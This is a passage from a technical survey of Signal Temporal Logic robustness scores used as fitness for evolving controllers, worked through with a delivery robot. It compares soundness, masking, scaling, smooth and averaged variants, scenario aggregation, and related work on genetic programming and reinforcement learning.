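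The run tabulated above shows how this works for G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,20] (g ≤ 0.3). The six rows have clearance margins of 4.6, 1.7, 0.4, 1.7, 4.8 and 6.3, so "always" scores the smallest, 0.4. The goal margins rise from −11.7 at the start to 0 at the end, so "eventually" scores the largest, 0. The whole formula gets the smaller of the two scores, which is 0.

For (d ≥ 0.5) U[0,20] (g ≤ 0.5), the best choice of t′ is second 20. The goal margin is then 0.2 and the lowest clearance margin up to that point is 0.4, so the run scores 0.2.

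The calculation needs a trace that covers the formula's horizon, which is the length of recording that can affect the result. For nested windows, the horizon is the sum of their upper limits. For example, F[0,15] G[0,5] (g ≤ 0.3) has a horizon of 20 seconds, because the five-second window can start up to 15 seconds ahead.

Because "if A then B" means "not A, or B", robustness has the awkward effect of scoring a robot that never triggers a safety rule above one that triggers the rule and obeys it. In the distance-based version of the braking rule, G[0,18] (d ≤ 1.5 → F[0,2] (v ≤ 0.2)), the score at each moment is the larger of d − 1.5 and the largest value of 0.2 − v in the next two seconds. Speed cannot fall below zero, so a robot that comes within 1.5 m of someone and stops dead scores at most 0.2. A robot that never comes within 3 m of anybody scores at least 1.5, even though both robots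 satisfy the true-or-false version of the rule.

### What the sign and the size mean

Robustness is sound, meaning that a trace with a positive score always satisfies the formula and a trace with a negative score always violates it. A trace that scores 0 may do either. If the closest approach is exactly 0.5 m, then "d ≥ 0.5" and "not (d ≥ 0.5)" both score 0, although only the first is true. The tabulated run scores 0 and satisfies its formula, but if the formula required g < 0.3, the run would violate it and still score 0. When the score is 0, a program that needs a verdict has to evaluate the formula in the ordinary true-or-false way.

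Hashemi and colleagues describe the score, called robustness, as an approximate signed distance between a trace and the boundary that separates satisfying traces from violating ones. Suppose an error changes every recorded value by at most 0.1 m, and each predicate's margin changes no faster than the signal it depends on. Then no margin changes by more than 0.1. Taking minimums, maximums or negations of the margins cannot enlarge that change, so the final score also changes by at most 0.1, and a run that scored 0.2 still satisfies the formula. In general, when the margins meet this condition, a disturbance smaller than the size of the robustness cannot change the verdict.

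The condition on margins is easy to break. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) expresses "too close to the human" as a squared distance below 0.25, which is the same half-metre threshold. At a distance of 2 m, the squared version has a margin of 3.75, but a shift of only 1.5 m reaches the threshold.

The distance can also be an underestimate, which is why Hashemi and colleagues call it approximate. For example, every possible trace satisfies "d ≥ 0.5 or d ≤ 0.7", but its score is only 0.1 when d = 0.6.

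The guarantee applies to changes in the recorded signals. A small push on the real robot may send it along a different route and shift the trace by metres, and scoring a whole set of starting states and disturbances requires further methods. For a single recording, though, the margin can help rule out violations between samples. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose recorded positions all avoid an obstacle while the path between two of them passes through it. The delivery robot's simulator records ten rows a second, so every moment lies within 0.05 seconds of a row. If robot and person approach each other at no more than 2 m/s combined, the distance can fall at most 0.1 m below the nearest recorded value. A clearance margin above 0.1 m therefore also covers the moments between rows.

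### Four runs of the delivery robot

For the formula G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,20] (g ≤ 0.3), two measurements determine the score of any run: the closest approach to a person and the closest distance to the goal. Here are four runs, with all values in metres:

| Run | Closest to a person | Closest to the goal | Clearance margin | Goal margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps clear and arrives | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | **+0.2** |
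| B: keeps clear, stops short | 0.9 | 2.0 | +0.4 | −1.7 | **−1.7** |
| C: hits a person and arrives | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 | **−0.5** |
| D: hits a person, stops short | 0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.7 | **−1.7** |

The sign is right in every row, but the order of the three failures is not one that a safety engineer would choose.

B and D tie because both stop 2 m from the goal. That is the larger violation, so the minimum does not depend on what happened to the person. An evolutionary search that selects by this score gives B no advantage over D. Mehdipour and colleagues call this masking, and others call it shadowing.

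A related weakness, called "locality", is that a single moment determines the score. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a car that swings out of its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two planned paths leave the lane by the same distance and have the same robustness for "always stay in the lane", although only one returns to it. Similarly, if a scenario starts the delivery robot 0.6 m from a person, no controller can score above 0.1, however much room it gives people afterwards.

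Hashemi and colleagues train neural-network controllers for tasks with thousands of time steps, and they save computation by focusing on the moment that determines the score. This sometimes makes training fail, and they then switch to a smoothed score that depends on the whole trace.

### Units and scales

C outranks B, so a controller that hits someone on its way to the goal scores better than one that harms nobody but stops 2 m short. The minimum gives a metre of missing clearance the same weight as a metre of missing progress, so C's 0.5 m shortfall counts as less serious than B's 1.7 m. Distance to a person cannot fall below zero, so the clearance margin is never worse than −0.5, while the goal margin starts at −11.7. As a result, any robot that keeps clear but stops more than 0.8 m from the goal ranks below a robot that hits someone and arrives.

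Changing the units can reverse the order of B and C. If the simulator recorded d in centimetres, the clearance requirement would become d ≥ 50 and the same runs would satisfy it. B would still score −1.7, but C and D would both score −50. B would then outrank C, as it should, but D's failure to arrive would not affect its score, because the score is a minimum.

Researchers who search for counterexamples in simulated cars and aircraft have met the same difficulty. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls it the scale problem and notes that the choice of units can affect how efficient a search is. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) describes it as the main obstacle when several requirements have to hold together.

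The usual remedy is to normalise each margin by dividing it by the range of its signal. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta consider this essential in practice. Their example is a robot whose position should be above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and whose battery charge should be above 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. At position 6, the raw score is 1 whether the charge is 31 or 100.

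For the delivery robot, one could divide each margin by its largest possible violation, 0.5 m for clearance and 11.7 m for the goal. The scores become about 0.02 for A, −0.15 for B, and −1 for both C and D. B now beats C, but a robot that comes 5 cm too close to someone and then arrives still beats B, with a score of −0.1. In a 50 m corridor, B would score about −0.03 for the same behaviour near people. Normalising determines how much clearance counts relative to progress, much as the weights in a sum do, and here that depends on the length of the building. Halder and colleagues, who had to combine distances, speeds and accelerations, set the ranges by hand and left automatic normalisation to future work.

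A rule that treats the two margins alike cannot account for the fact that one of them concerns a person. Requiring candidates to meet the safety condition before their progress counts directly corrects the ranking of B and C. The alternatives below mostly address other defects.

### Smoothing the minimum

The minimum has sharp corners where one margin takes over from another, which hampers optimisation methods that follow slopes. A common substitute for the smallest of the numbers a₁, …, aₘ is

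−(1/k) · log( e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ) )

where k sets the sharpness. Every number influences the result, and the smallest has the most influence. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, show that this value never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most log(m)/k.

If the "and" in the robot's formula is computed with k = 1, B scores −1.82 and D scores −1.96, which breaks the tie and exposes the hidden collision. However, A scores −0.40, which wrongly indicates that it violates the formula. With k = 10, A's score is correctly positive, at 0.19, but B and D differ by less than a millionth.

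The error grows with the number of values combined. "Always" over 201 rows combines 201 margins, so with k = 10 the shortfall can reach 0.53 m, which is more than A's clearance margin. Keeping the shortfall below 1 cm would require a k of at least about 530.

The matching formula for the maximum, (1/k) · log( e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ) ), overestimates it, which is worse. If a robot spends the entire run parked half a metre from the goal, its goal margin is always −0.2. With k = 10, "eventually" scores +0.33 even though the robot never arrives, so the smooth score is not sound.

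Gilpin and colleagues restored soundness by replacing only the maximum, using an average that gives exponentially greater weight to larger numbers. An average cannot exceed the largest number, so the parked robot scores −0.2. Both substitutes now err downwards, so a positive score guarantees satisfaction, but a negative score no longer guarantees violation, as run A showed. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, constructed a measure for which a negative score always means a violation. They consider that guarantee far more important in a search for counterexamples. Both papers print the rule for "until" with its two subformulas exchanged, so copying it from either would introduce an error.

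An evolutionary algorithm gains less from smoothing than a gradient method does, because it never computes a slope. Smoothing can still break ties between candidates, and the algorithm can limit the drawbacks by changing k during the search. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the common practice in deep learning of starting with a soft approximation and sharpening it towards the end. A designer can also work around the loss of soundness by computing the exact robustness of the same trace and using that to judge whether the trace satisfies the formula.

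### Averaging the margins

Other measures sum or average the margins over the run, so every moment contributes. A plain average is unsound because a long safe stretch can outweigh a second of contact, as it can with average distance to the nearest person. Mehdipour and colleagues report the same defect in two earlier average-based measures, whose users had to add further constraints to guarantee correct results.

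Their own measure, arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, avoids this by treating satisfaction and violation separately. If any part of an "and" fails, the score is the average of the parts' margins, with positive margins counted as zero so that they cannot cancel a bad one. If all parts hold, the score is the geometric mean of (1 + margin) across the parts, minus 1. "Always" works the same way over time. "Eventually" averages the positive margins over its window, so a run scores higher if it meets the condition for longer. A positive AGM score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it.

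For the delivery robot, the rule for "eventually" would favour a robot that stops at the goal over one that drives across it, although the formula does not require stopping. It would also reward arriving sooner, and therefore hurrying past people.

AGM robustness breaks the tie between B and D in the right direction, but among failing runs, averaging over time brings back the earlier problem of ranking a brief collision above a longer, milder violation. On raw margins, one second of full contact in an otherwise safe 20-second run scores about −0.025 for "always", while a robot that stays 0.4 m from someone throughout, without touching them, scores −0.1.

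The score can also no longer be read as a distance from violation. Mehdipour and colleagues calculate that margins of 0.2 and 1 give a score of 0.55, but a loss of 0.3 from the smaller margin is enough to violate the formula. *RRT$^\eta$* (2026), which uses AGM robustness for motion planning, gives the example of a robot that passes an obstacle with a margin of 0.1 and reaches its target with a margin of 0.9. The usual robustness is 0.1, but the AGM rule for "and" gives 0.45, which barely reflects how close the robot came to the obstacle.

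Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) proved in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* that no rule for "and" can be sound, smooth everywhere, and idempotent, meaning that it returns x when all its parts score x. Suppose one of two margins is zero and the other is positive. A sound, smooth rule has to return zero, however large the positive margin is, because the score must change sign when the first margin does. So when both margins are zero, raising either one alone leaves the score at zero. If the rule is smooth at that point, raising both by the same tiny amount also leaves the score at zero, to a first approximation, but an idempotent rule would have to return that amount.

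They therefore no longer required the measure to be smooth at points where two margins tie for lowest. They also required that, starting from equal margins, increasing any one of them should raise the score. Their new measure meets these conditions with a weighted average in which the lowest margin counts most. A parameter ν determines how closely it follows the ordinary minimum.

Applied only at the "and", to the raw margins in metres, the measures rank the four runs as follows:

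| Rule for "and" | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | +0.20 | −1.70 | −0.50 | −1.70 |
| Smooth minimum, k = 1 | −0.40 | −1.82 | −0.90 | −1.96 |
| AGM | +0.30 | −0.85 | −0.25 | −1.10 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | +0.21 | −1.67 | −0.49 | −1.61 |

All four rank C above B. The last row also ranks D above B, so the run with a collision scores higher than the otherwise identical run without one. This happens because, as Varnai and Dimarogonas point out, their conditions, which include keeping the ranking the same when all margins grow in proportion, force the score to fall in some places as a margin improves. If one margin stays at −1 while the other rises from −1, the score must first rise and then fall back towards −1. The change in the robot's clearance margin from −0.5 to +0.4 lies in the range where the score falls. This may be harmless in a learning task with interchangeable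 goals, but it is a serious fault in a safety score.

### Margins in time

Time robustness measures how long a condition keeps its current truth value, rather than its margin in metres. In one of the versions that Halder and colleagues compare, a true predicate's score is the number of time steps for which it will stay true, and a false predicate's score is minus the number for which it will stay false. Another version counts time steps backwards from the present, and a third uses both directions.

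Time robustness suits deadlines. The tabulated run violates F[0,15] (g ≤ 0.3) because the robot doesn't come within 0.3 m of the goal until about second 20. The run's time robustness is about −5 seconds, which a designer can read as "five seconds late". Time robustness is measured in seconds for every predicate, so designers don't have to weigh metres against metres per second.

However, the measure ignores the size of a violation, so one second at 0.49 m from a person scores the same as one second of full contact. A positive score still guarantees satisfaction and a negative one violation, but a violation that occupies a single row of the recording scores zero, so undecided cases become more common.

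Halder and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their measure adds the size of a predicate's violation to the time it will last, with a weight that the designer sets, and keeps the ordinary minimum and maximum for everything else. They wanted the score to be traceable to individual requirements, which averaging can obscure. In their example, one averaging measure turns margins of −100 and 0.1 into −50. But because their measure keeps the minimum, one requirement can still mask another, as in run D.

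Halder and colleagues compared eleven measures, first on hand-drawn paths for the car that passes a broken-down vehicle. At one point in the manoeuvre, eleven paths that steered back towards the lane all had the same ordinary robustness, but different values under the new measure and several averaging measures. In a second test, a simulated car at a junction had to move aside for an ambulance and then return to its lane. It did so under every measure except the time robustness that covers both directions in time, under which it left the road. These tests cover only two situations and one requirement. Halder and colleagues did not rank the measures by driving quality over their 1,750 other scenarios, because the outcome depends heavily on parameters and specifications. Scoring a path took between 0.9 and 1.6 microseconds, out of more than 350 milliseconds for each round of planning, so computing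 time is no obstacle.

### How the choice affects learning

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested three measures on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions, visiting each at least once in every four seconds. Their learning algorithm works much like an evolution strategy. They ran it 25 times for each measure, with no, weak or strong guidance from a hand-designed controller. The table shows how often it found a feasible solution:

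| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

In the successful runs, the new measure reached satisfaction 20–25% sooner than ordinary robustness. Without guidance, it succeeded in fewer runs (15 against 21), so its speed may come with lower reliability. The test involved only one task, and the six-run difference could be due to chance.

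AGM did badly, and Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the learning algorithm handles jumps in the AGM score poorly. For example, if the delivery robot's goal margin is 0.2 and its clearance margin shrinks towards zero, the score approaches 0.095 and then drops abruptly to 0. They also conjecture that AGM rewards large improvements in one part of the formula too much, which leads the search towards solutions that neglect the other parts.

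The evidence from CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its noise, is more favourable to AGM. Ilyes and colleagues used CMA-ES to replan a robot's path repeatedly as it moved. Locality is especially harmful in this setting because a past close pass limits the score of every future plan. In one example, ordinary robustness accepted a plan that came within 0.13 m of a person, because an earlier close pass by an obstacle had already limited the score to 0.1. Their alternative, robustness-to-go, counts past moments only as satisfied or violated and measures margins only from the present onwards. It is sound, and in the same example it led to a plan that kept 0.79 m away.

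Each measure was tested in 50 simulations of each task. When the robot had to stay inside a moving region, it succeeded 80% of the time with ordinary robustness, 96% with robustness-to-go and 98% with AGM. When it had to reach a goal while avoiding walls and a moving person, the success rates were 68%, 74% and 72%, too close to show which measure was better. In the second task, AGM led the robot nearer to the walls because good margins elsewhere made up for a narrow one.

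So AGM's failures in the earlier experiment may be due more to the algorithm than to the measure. CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, which the size of a jump does not affect. The gains from robustness-to-go may not carry over to evolved controllers, because an evolutionary search usually scores each run after it has ended, when nothing is left to plan.

A single score for the whole run may not be enough. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares using robustness alone as the reward in reinforcement learning with using a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which parts of the formula the run has already dealt with. In five simulated environments, controllers trained on robustness alone had difficulty learning requirements with time limits, while those trained with the reward machine always or nearly always satisfied the formula. Controllers trained with a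 version of the machine that used only true-or-false steps satisfied it about as often. Adding robustness values to the steps mainly widened the margin by which controllers satisfied the formula.

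## Using robustness as the fitness of a controller

Robustness scores a single run, but an evolutionary algorithm has to choose between controllers, and a controller that does well in one scenario may hit a person in another. The algorithm therefore has to run each candidate in several scenarios and combine the scores into one fitness value.

### One generation of the search

Suppose the search for a delivery-robot controller maintains 60 candidates and tests each of them in 20 scenarios. One generation then goes like this:

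1. The simulator runs every candidate in every scenario, which produces 1,200 traces.
2. A monitor computes the robustness of each trace for G[0,20] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,20] (g ≤ 0.3).
3. The algorithm combines each candidate's 20 scores into one fitness value.
4. It keeps the 15 candidates with the highest fitness.
5. It mutates and recombines these to make 45 new candidates, which join the survivors in the next generation.

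All the candidates in a generation should run in the same 20 scenarios. Otherwise, one may win only because it met fewer people. Drawing new scenarios for each generation keeps the population from adapting to one fixed set, but an unchanged candidate's fitness then varies between generations.

None of these steps requires a gradient, or slope. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, describe this as a main advantage of evolution strategies, which can therefore work with discrete choices and with simulators that have no usable gradients. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, tested a method that uses gradients computed through the simulator to train a neural network to increase a smoothed robustness score. The method did well on a robot arm but failed completely on a four-legged walking robot, probably because the simulator's approximate gradients did not match the abrupt dynamics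 of walking.

Evolving a controller this way takes many runs. A hundred generations of the search above take 120,000 runs, or about four weeks of robot time. Simulators can shorten this by running faster than real time and in parallel, but Curcio and colleagues point out that evolution strategies need many more evaluations than deep reinforcement learning. They also warn of local optima, where every small change makes the controller worse even though a much better one exists.

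### Combining the scenarios

The third step can decide whether a dangerous controller survives. Here are invented scores for three controllers in four scenarios:

| Controller | Person in doorway | Person steps out | Person approaches | Two people abreast | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.40 | **0.09** | −0.40 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.05** |
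| R | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

P ranks first by average robustness, even though it comes within 10 cm of someone when two people walk side by side, because its large margins in the three easier scenarios make up for that. Q ranks first by worst-case robustness because it is the only controller that satisfies the formula every time.

Worst-case fitness also has a weakness, because a single impossible scenario can determine which candidates are selected. Suppose a person stands on the goal throughout one of the 20 scenarios, as in the earlier example. A robot that stops at the required 0.5 m has a clearance margin of 0 and a goal margin of −0.2, so it scores −0.2. A robot that moves in to 0.4 m has a margin of −0.1 for both and scores −0.1, the best possible result. Once the candidates handle the other scenarios reasonably well, this one determines their fitness, and selection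 favours robots that come too close.

As a compromise, *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) averages the scores but counts any score above a cap as equal to the cap, so extra margin in an easy scenario does not raise the average. The capped average reaches the cap only if every sampled run scores at least that much. With a cap of 0.1, the controllers in the table have capped averages of −0.025 (P), 0.05 (Q) and 0.0125 (R), which puts Q first and P last.

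In a simulated driving task, Meng and Fan found that the height of the cap affected how often their networks obeyed the traffic rules in validation. The rate was 79% with a cap of 0, 91% with a cap of 0.1, and about 96% with caps from 0.5 to 1. A cap of 0 does not reward margin, so a small error in a new situation can turn a pass into a violation. They trained the networks by gradient descent, and their figures depend on the units of that task. The delivery robot, for example, cannot score above 0.3, so a cap of 0.5 would have no effect.

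None of these rules corrects the imbalance between clearance and progress. A robot that scores 0.2 in three scenarios but stops 5 m short of the goal in the fourth, waiting behind someone, has an average of about −1.0 and a worst case of −4.7. A robot that hits a person in all four scenarios but always reaches the goal scores −0.5 by either rule, so it ranks higher.

### Selection by rank

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) describes three common ways to choose survivors. Elitism keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranking candidates, tournament selection compares candidates in pairs and eliminates the lower-scoring one, and rank selection gives each candidate a chance of survival based on its rank. All three use only the order of the scores. CMA-ES does too, which *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution* (2025)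 considers an advantage when each candidate's score is only a rough estimate from a limited number of runs.

With such methods, multiplying every fitness value by ten changes nothing. Cubing each run's score also changes nothing if fitness is the worst score across runs, because cubing preserves order. But it can change the ranking when fitness is an average. Cubing the scores in the table before averaging them would move P from first place to last, because it shrinks the small positive scores much more than the one large violation.

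Rescaling a single predicate, however, changes which margin is the smallest. In the earlier example, recording the distance to people in centimetres reversed the order of a collision and a late delivery, and selection by rank would use that reversed order to choose the parents of the next generation.

Some evolution strategies also use the size of the scores. Basic random search, which Curcio and colleagues extended, tries each random change to a network's weights and its opposite, and moves further in a direction the more the two scores differ. A single run with a score of −11 can influence the next step far more than a run at −0.5 that involved a collision.

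### Where the search stalls

Robustness removes much of the bootstrap problem, since a robot that gets within 7 m of the goal now outranks one that gets within 9 m. But flat regions remain. The delivery robot starts 12 m from its goal, and "eventually" counts only its closest approach, so every controller that stands still, spins or reverses scores exactly −11.7, whatever it does to the people around it. Selection cannot favour any candidate until one happens to drive forwards.

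That may not take long with one goal, but two goals can produce a much larger flat region. Suppose the robot starts midway between two delivery points, 6 m from each, and has to visit both:

F[0,20] (g₁ ≤ 0.3) ∧ F[0,20] (g₂ ≤ 0.3)

A robot that never moves scores −5.7, and so does one that drives to the first point and stops there, because it never gets any closer to the second. A robot that rolls 1 m one way and then 1 m past its starting point the other way scores −4.7, so it outranks the one that completed half of the task. The search therefore has to progress through wider and wider swings, although combining "go left" with "go right" would be a more natural way to build the behaviour.

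The formula for a single delivery has a similar problem with safety, because the goal margin alone sets the score until the robot gets within 0.8 m of the goal. Until then, selection favors progress regardless of collisions, and pushing through people is often the quickest way forward. By the time clearance affects fitness, the whole population may descend from robots that push, and mutation has to add avoidance to controllers that were not selected for it.

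Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, describe the opposite case. For their simulated walking and hopping robots, the margin for forward progress can keep growing, while safety margins, such as those for height and tilt, stay within a narrow range. The minimum is therefore usually a safety margin, and moving faster does not raise it. They regard this as a defect and propose a smoother measure that mixes the minimum with the sum but is no longer sound. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, see the same property as a strength, because it concentrates learning on whichever part of the task is currently the bottleneck. That works if small changes to the controller can improve the bottleneck. Otherwise, as with the robot parked at one of two delivery points, improvements elsewhere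 go unrewarded.

Longer horizons can make all this harder. A small change to the controller alters the robot's position a little at first and perhaps by metres a minute later, so a mutation that improves behaviour at one moment is more likely to worsen it at another. "Always" also takes the minimum over more moments, any one of which can make the whole score low.

### Breeding programs with a model checker

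Gal Katz and Doron Peled worked on a related problem from 2008 onwards, with computer programs instead of robots and LTL instead of STL. They evolved programs and scored them with a model checker, a tool that examines every possible execution of a finite-state program. *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2014) gives an overview of the work.

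An ordinary model checker returns "yes" or "no", which would leave most candidates tied at "no". Katz and Peled extended it to distinguish four levels for each required property:

1. No execution satisfies the property.
2. Some executions satisfy it and others do not.
3. An execution can violate it only by making infinitely many choices that avoid a path to success.
4. Every execution satisfies it.

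At level 3, a program can fail only if its open choices keep turning out badly forever. If it made those choices at random, it would satisfy the property with probability 1.

Their main test was mutual exclusion, a classic problem that Edsger Dijkstra described in 1965. Two processes run at the same time and share a resource, such as a printer, that only one may use at once. The part of a program that uses the resource is its critical section. The processes can communicate only through a few shared bits, and the task is to write the code that each runs before entering its critical section and after leaving it. Katz and Peled ordered the requirements by priority:

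| Priority | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two processes are never in their critical sections together |
| 2 | A process that leaves its critical section eventually returns to its other work |
| 3 | A process that wants to enter eventually does so if the other is not competing |
| 4 | If both want to enter, at least one eventually does; in the stricter version, every process that wants to enter eventually does |

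The first is a safety property and the rest are liveness properties. A program earned no credit for liveness while it violated safety. Without this rule, a program that lets both processes in at any time would score well, since it satisfies every property except safety, the most important one. The fitness also included a small penalty for program length to discourage useless code.

Each run started with 150 random programs, stored as trees of assignments, conditions and loops. In every round, the system picked five programs at random and made 150 mutants of them. A mutation could replace a branch of the tree with a new random one, wrap code in a new instruction such as a loop, replace an instruction with one of its own parts, or delete a branch. Katz and Peled did not use crossover because they considered its value controversial. The system then chose five of the 155 parents and mutants to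 return to the population, with fitter programs more likely to be chosen. A run ended when a program met the whole specification or after 2,000 rounds, which allowed up to 300,000 mutants.

Katz and Peled describe in detail one search that had three shared bits, allowed only simple conditions, and required that neither process wait forever. Many runs first settled on programs that used two bits. In the example they print, each process raises a flag to request entry, and if both flags are up, process 1 always lowers its flag and gives way to process 0. This program, which scored 94.34, never deadlocks, but process 1 may never get its turn.

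Two mutations repaired it. The first added a line after the critical section that records in the third bit which process used the section last. Nothing read that bit yet, so the new line only made the program longer and lowered its fitness slightly. The second changed the condition in the waiting loop so that the process that used the section last gives way. The resulting program scored 96.70 and satisfied every requirement. It closely resembles Dekker's algorithm, a classic solution to the problem. The search could keep the slightly worse program long enough to improve it because selection favoured higher scores without excluding lower ones.

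In later searches, the system found algorithms other than Dekker's. Using operators that treat the two processes slightly differently, it produced two that Katz and Peled consider arguably simpler than Peterson's, another classic solution. When they added more bits and stricter conditions, including a requirement that a waiting process check only its own bits, the system found an algorithm similar to one Joep Kessels published in 1982. These results are impressive for random mutation, but people had chosen the building blocks and constraints, partly with the known algorithms in mind. The overview does not report how often runs succeed.

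Katz and Peled also evolved short programs without loops, replacing the model checker with a solver that can prove a program correct for all inputs. The solver's results gave only three levels of fitness: correct for no input, for some, or for all. To make the fitness less coarse, they ran each program on inputs on which earlier candidates had failed. When the task was to average two whole numbers, rounding down, the first serious candidate added them and halved the sum, which fails if the sum is too large for the computer to store. The next halved each number before adding them, which gives a wrong answer if both are odd. The third avoided both errors, and the solver proved it correct.

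A model checker cannot examine every execution of a robot among people, so the robot's fitness has to come from recorded runs. The four levels measure how widely a property holds across executions, whereas robustness measures how clearly it holds in one. For the delivery robot, the closest equivalent of the levels would be the share of scenarios in which a controller satisfies the formula. The safety-first rule carries over more directly, and it would stop collisions from ranking above failed deliveries, which no way of combining scenarios does.

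### Comparison with hand-made rewards

Li and colleagues compared robustness with hand-written scores. They defined a temporal logic similar to STL but without required time limits, because a designer who has to guess a deadline for each step may set one that the robot cannot meet. Their learning algorithm, which they describe as reinforcement learning, works much like the cross-entropy method, but it gives better runs more weight instead of keeping only the best ones.

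In the first of two simulated tasks, an arm with three joints had to reach a goal and stay there without touching either of two obstacles. One of two hand-made rewards gave 5 points at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 everywhere else. The other was a weighted sum of the distances to the goal and the obstacles, and Li and colleagues chose the weights by systematic search. In the second task, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order and avoid three obstacles.

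On the first task, the tuned sum of distances did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did considerably better, and the point-based reward failed to produce a useful controller because the arm rarely earned any points. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment with four random seeds. They measured all the results by robustness, which favours the controllers trained on it. They chose this measure because positive robustness guarantees that the arm has done the task, whereas a high total of hand-made points does not.

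Their test on a real robot avoids this objection because they counted successes. A two-armed Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required its gripper to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, stay closed until then and stay open afterwards. After 80 rounds of ten six-second attempts, the controller trained on robustness succeeded in ten out of ten trials. The one trained on a hand-made reward never learned when to open the gripper. However, better weights for that reward might have worked. Li and colleagues had tuned them by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was not feasible.

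Robustness also needed some tuning, because the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100 and the other margins were on a different scale. Li and colleagues normalised the gripper's margins by hand, since the robot might otherwise have worked on only one part of the task.

They also removed the toaster during training and let the arm pass through the space it would occupy, with a penalty that grew with depth. The search can then follow the slope of the penalty, whereas a real collision would end the attempt. But the robustness function they print for this part takes the larger of the two avoidance margins, and avoiding both the table and the toaster requires the smaller. As printed, the function would allow the gripper to enter the toaster as long as it was not also in the table. This may be only a misprint, but the same mistake in the code would remove a safety requirement without causing an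 error message.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The more recent *TGPO* experiments compare several methods, including an evolutionary one. Meng and colleagues set ten STL tasks in each of five simulated environments: a point moving on a plane, a wheeled robot, a robot arm, a quadrotor drone and a four-legged "ant". A typical formula required the robot to visit several regions within certain time windows and avoid other regions.

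The evolutionary competitor was the cross-entropy method, with robustness as fitness. In each round it drew 512 sets of network weights and kept the 32 whose controllers had the highest robustness. Each search ran for 1,000 to 4,000 rounds, so it tried about half a million to two million controllers.

Meng and colleagues' own method, TGPO, breaks the formula into subgoals and assigns a time to each, such as "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". It then uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that heads for the next subgoal, with a reward at every step. A robot that has visited one of two delivery points gets credit for that and begins to earn reward for approaching the other. The full version, TGPO*, also learns which timings are promising. Its success rates, averaged over ten tasks and seven random seeds, compare with those of its competitors as follows:

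| Environment | TGPO* | Competing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Point on a plane | 87.5% | best 84.1% (reinforcement learning with a record of past states) |
| Quadrotor | 86.5% | most below 10% |
| Ant | 61.6% | most below 10% |

Meng and colleagues show the cross-entropy method's success rates only in a bar chart, but TGPO* had the highest overall success rate in every environment, even though its competitors had ten attempts from each starting state, with only the best counted, and TGPO* had one. The cross-entropy method also took 21–36% longer to train.

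TGPO* changes the controller's inputs and feedback as well as the algorithm, so the gap does not show that evolution is a poor way to search. Meng and colleagues removed some of these parts in the simplest environment. With robustness as the only reward, success fell from 89% to 12%. With most of the reward terms in place but no clock or record of completed subgoals among the controller's inputs, it fell to 11%. Reinforcement learning has particular difficulty with a single score at the end of a run, so the drop to 12% probably exaggerates the loss for an evolutionary method. The drop to 11% is relevant to any controller, because one that cannot tell whether it has already visited A may be unable to carry out the task "visit A, then B", however good the search is. An evolutionary experiment could supply the same inputs and use the same step-by-step rewards as fitness, but Meng and colleagues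 did not test this.

Meng and colleagues varied the length of the simpler tasks on the plane from 50 to 1,000 steps. The evolutionary cross-entropy method roughly maintained its performance, while the three competing reinforcement-learning methods did well on short runs and much worse on long ones. They suggest that this is because the cross-entropy method optimises whole runs. A learner that receives one reward after 1,000 steps has to work out which steps contributed to it, whereas evolutionary search evaluates the controller as a whole. These tasks used a point that moves wherever the controller directs it, so the result may not hold for a walking robot, whose early mistakes have larger consequences.

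Meng and Fan (2023) compared their neural network with a cross-entropy method that maximised robustness. The cross-entropy method was slightly more accurate on three of six tasks, including steering a ship around obstacles, and much less accurate on the other three. Meng and Fan suspected that it benefited from short horizons, of 10 to 25 steps, and from having few actions to choose. It was also much slower in use than the network. A version of the network with a backup planner was more accurate than the cross-entropy method on all six tasks and about three times as fast.

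### Evolving behaviour trees and programs

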